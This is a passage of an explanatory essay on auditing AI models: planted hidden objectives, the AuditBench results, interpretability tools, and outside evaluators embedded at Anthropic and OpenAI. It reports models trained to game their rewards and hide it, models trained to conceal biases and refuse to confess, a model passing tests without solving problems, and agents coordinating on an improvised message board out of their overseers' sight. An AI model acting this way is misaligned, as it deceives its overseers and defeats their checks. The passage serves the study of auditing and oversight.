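A circuit is a set of features and the connections through which some features produce others. Tracing a circuit recovers part of the procedure the network has learned, which is the knowledge Creel said engineers lacked. Researchers have traced circuits for simple tasks in detail, but in 2024 Casper and colleagues wrote that doing so for whole large models was an open challenge.

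Features and circuits are hypotheses until somebody intervenes. Researchers can add a pattern v to the activations while the model is running, or take it away, and see whether the output changes:

new activations = a + s × v

The number s sets the strength of the push. Karvonen and Marks used a related method after finding that realistic hiring instructions made models favour some groups of applicants. They located internal patterns that tracked an applicant's race and sex, and neutralised them while the models judged the résumés. The gaps between groups typically fell below 1 per cent. An outside auditor could have shown that names affected the result, but Karvonen and Marks also showed where in the model that influence could be removed.

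### Searching for a planted fault

The fairest way to compare kinds of access is to plant a fault in a model and see who finds it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in how training rewarded it, then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong, and three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (2026) by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues. Human auditors can therefore find a well-hidden fault. But four teams are too few to separate the effect of reading a model's internals from that of searching its training data, and the same people can't repeat the test once they know the answer.

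Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with a program that can repeat the audit any number of times. They gave each of their versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests, or praising the work of Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally. They used two methods to teach each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess, which made 56 models. The auditor, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model, use one extra tool and submit ten guesses, but it never saw the training data. It made 16 attempts with each tool on each model.

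| Extra tool | Attempts that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Black-box: writing the start of the model's answer for it | 51.6% |
| Black-box: making the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Black-box: making the model continue plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| White-box: adding a pattern associated with honesty | 22.3% |

In the three most successful set-ups, a helper model wrote many varied prompts for the auditor. Without that help, the same black-box methods did no better than ordinary chat. These methods also require more control than a chatbot's website gives its users, who usually can't write part of the chatbot's answer or leave the chat format.

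The white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by between three and four points on models that had been more thoroughly trained to resist confessing. The honesty pattern was harmful because it often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted effort on these.

Inspection clearly helped in one case. Some of the models spoke sceptically of proposals to regulate AI, and by chatting with one of them, the auditor noticed this in only 1 of 16 attempts. A sparse autoencoder found features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led the auditor to ask about policy. The auditor then succeeded in 8 of 16 attempts. An activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words, raised this to 14, but two of the black-box tools reached 15. Sheshadri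 and colleagues, several of whom work on interpretability, conclude that overall, sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

The auditor was partly responsible for the failure. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problems. The sparse autoencoder picked out features related to the format of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A human expert might have done better with the same clue. However, planted faults may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally, because this kind of narrow training leaves fairly clear traces in a model's activations.

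### Seeing the data instead

The experiment also suggests that some of the benefit attributed to inspection comes from learning what a model was trained on. None of the white-box tools revealed the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers. The auditor found it in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two of the models by making them write the user's next message. The models invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, because their training examples included such people. The auditor then compared how the models treated staff of different companies.

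Activations can also reveal what a model was fine-tuned on. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues in which an agent compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The agent identified the subject of the training material much more accurately than agents that could only ask the model questions.

An auditor with the training data would not need to investigate in this way. Half of the models had learned their behaviour from 40,000 invented documents that described it, and the rest from 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it. An auditor who read even a small sample would probably have solved most of the cases in an afternoon. Reading the data would settle fewer cases for a commercial model, because its training data is far larger and a fault may come from the way the model was rewarded rather than from any document. Even so, it would make little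 sense for an auditor to spend weeks decoding activations to recover information that the developer could hand over.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Inspection can also help people judge a system that is better at its task than they are. The masters who lost to Thompson's chess table had nobody to explain its moves. In a 2025 study, Schut and colleagues tried to get something like explanations from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They looked for patterns in its activations that corresponded to ideas in its play, and kept those that they could teach to another network and that seemed new compared with human games.

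Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these ideas, studied AlphaZero's choices, and tried again with new positions. All four did better the second time, though the group was small and practice alone may account for some of the improvement. The researchers used AlphaZero's internals to choose which positions were worth studying, while the players learned from the moves and never looked at its activations. This was a modest use of white-box access, but it gave people a standard for judging moves that they might otherwise have dismissed as mistakes.

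### What the European Commission can demand

Most of these experiments used open models or had the owner's cooperation. The EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to investigate general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, whether or not the owner cooperates. The Commission can demand documents from the developer. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer complies with the law, or if the Commission is investigating a Union-wide risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

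For such an evaluation, the Commission can request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This wording seems broad enough to cover activations and gradients, although the Act does not name them. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power is most useful to the public if the Commission has staff or experts who can interpret what they receive, as with the trade secrets in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

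### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In the United States, access still depends mainly on the companies' consent. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". The negotiations that followed were difficult, and on 5 October both companies still wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to a Reuters report carried in The Indian Express's *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

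On 15 October Anthropic announced that six employees of METR had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged papers and the models' architecture remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require certain kinds of redaction, which METR may criticise publicly without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators work under tighter restrictions. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons section of a risk report, needs approval to publish.

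Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company calls the parallel imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank does not choose its examiners. Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, part of Accenture, which already had a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody with significant other business with a laboratory should assess it. METR is more independent because it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

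METR had privileged access when it reviewed the section on the automation of AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and badly framed questions. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it had seen five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR needed documents, but not gradients, to make this solid criticism of Anthropic's reasoning.

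A later METR report shows how redaction weakens such work. From 12 August to 29 October, in a project separate from the embedded scheme, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that the details would have shown other developers how to go faster. He may be right, but criticism needs evidence that others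 can check, and very few people can check the evidence behind this report.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI signed its agreements on 16 November, with four organisations. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could work covertly against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; it can publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
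| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | At first, that run only |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no published results about models that OpenAI keeps internal |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The four evaluators will see unreleased models, training data and monitoring records, which is far more than outsiders can see but less than employees can. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the evaluators seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers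 worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says that no standards for such arrangements exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

The restriction on conversations is the most likely to hide something important. In the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, some employees knew about the agents' improvised message board, but the leaders responsible for detection did not. An evaluator with a fixed list of documents and contacts could easily have missed it too. thezvi adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Apollo or METR would need access to the company's records and staff, more than to its model weights, to check this.

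### Whether inspection is fast enough

Wiener's condition includes the time critics take to understand a system as well as to notice a fault, and inspection can be slow. METR's judgement on the February risk report appeared on 8 May, more than two months after the report. According to its list, METR published its reviews of two sections of the August report on 20 October and 5 November. The dates in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* suggest that Anthropic finished training at least one new model, and probably two, during its 11-week study of the speed of development. If development has doubled in speed, 11 weeks now bring as much change as 22 weeks did a year earlier, and a review that takes as long as before is further out of date when it appears.

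The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had too much material and too little time. They had two days at OpenAI, then two more visits, for a total of six days. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described in their report as having much worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' results often lacked key details or were wrong, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

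Some kinds of inspection are much quicker. Once researchers have trained a probe, running it takes one multiplication for each activation, so a developer could check every word a model produces and halt the model when the probe's score passes a limit. The developer would then notice the faults that the probe covers almost immediately. Probes do little against a danger that nobody has thought of. Wiener made the same objection to failsafe devices.

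Developers can also inspect models earlier. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's researchers will analyse models during training. If they find that a model is learning to evade its monitors, OpenAI can stop the run before the model has acted on anything outside the company. This is closer to what Wiener asked for, which was that people compare intermediate results with what they expected.

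Resident evaluators also save time, because they do not have to negotiate access after an accident. Anthropic and METR took 33 days from Amodei's pledge to agree terms, and OpenAI and its four evaluators took 65. The announced terms cover what evaluators may see and publish, but do not let them stop a training run. An evaluator who found something alarming would still have to persuade somebody at the company to stop it.
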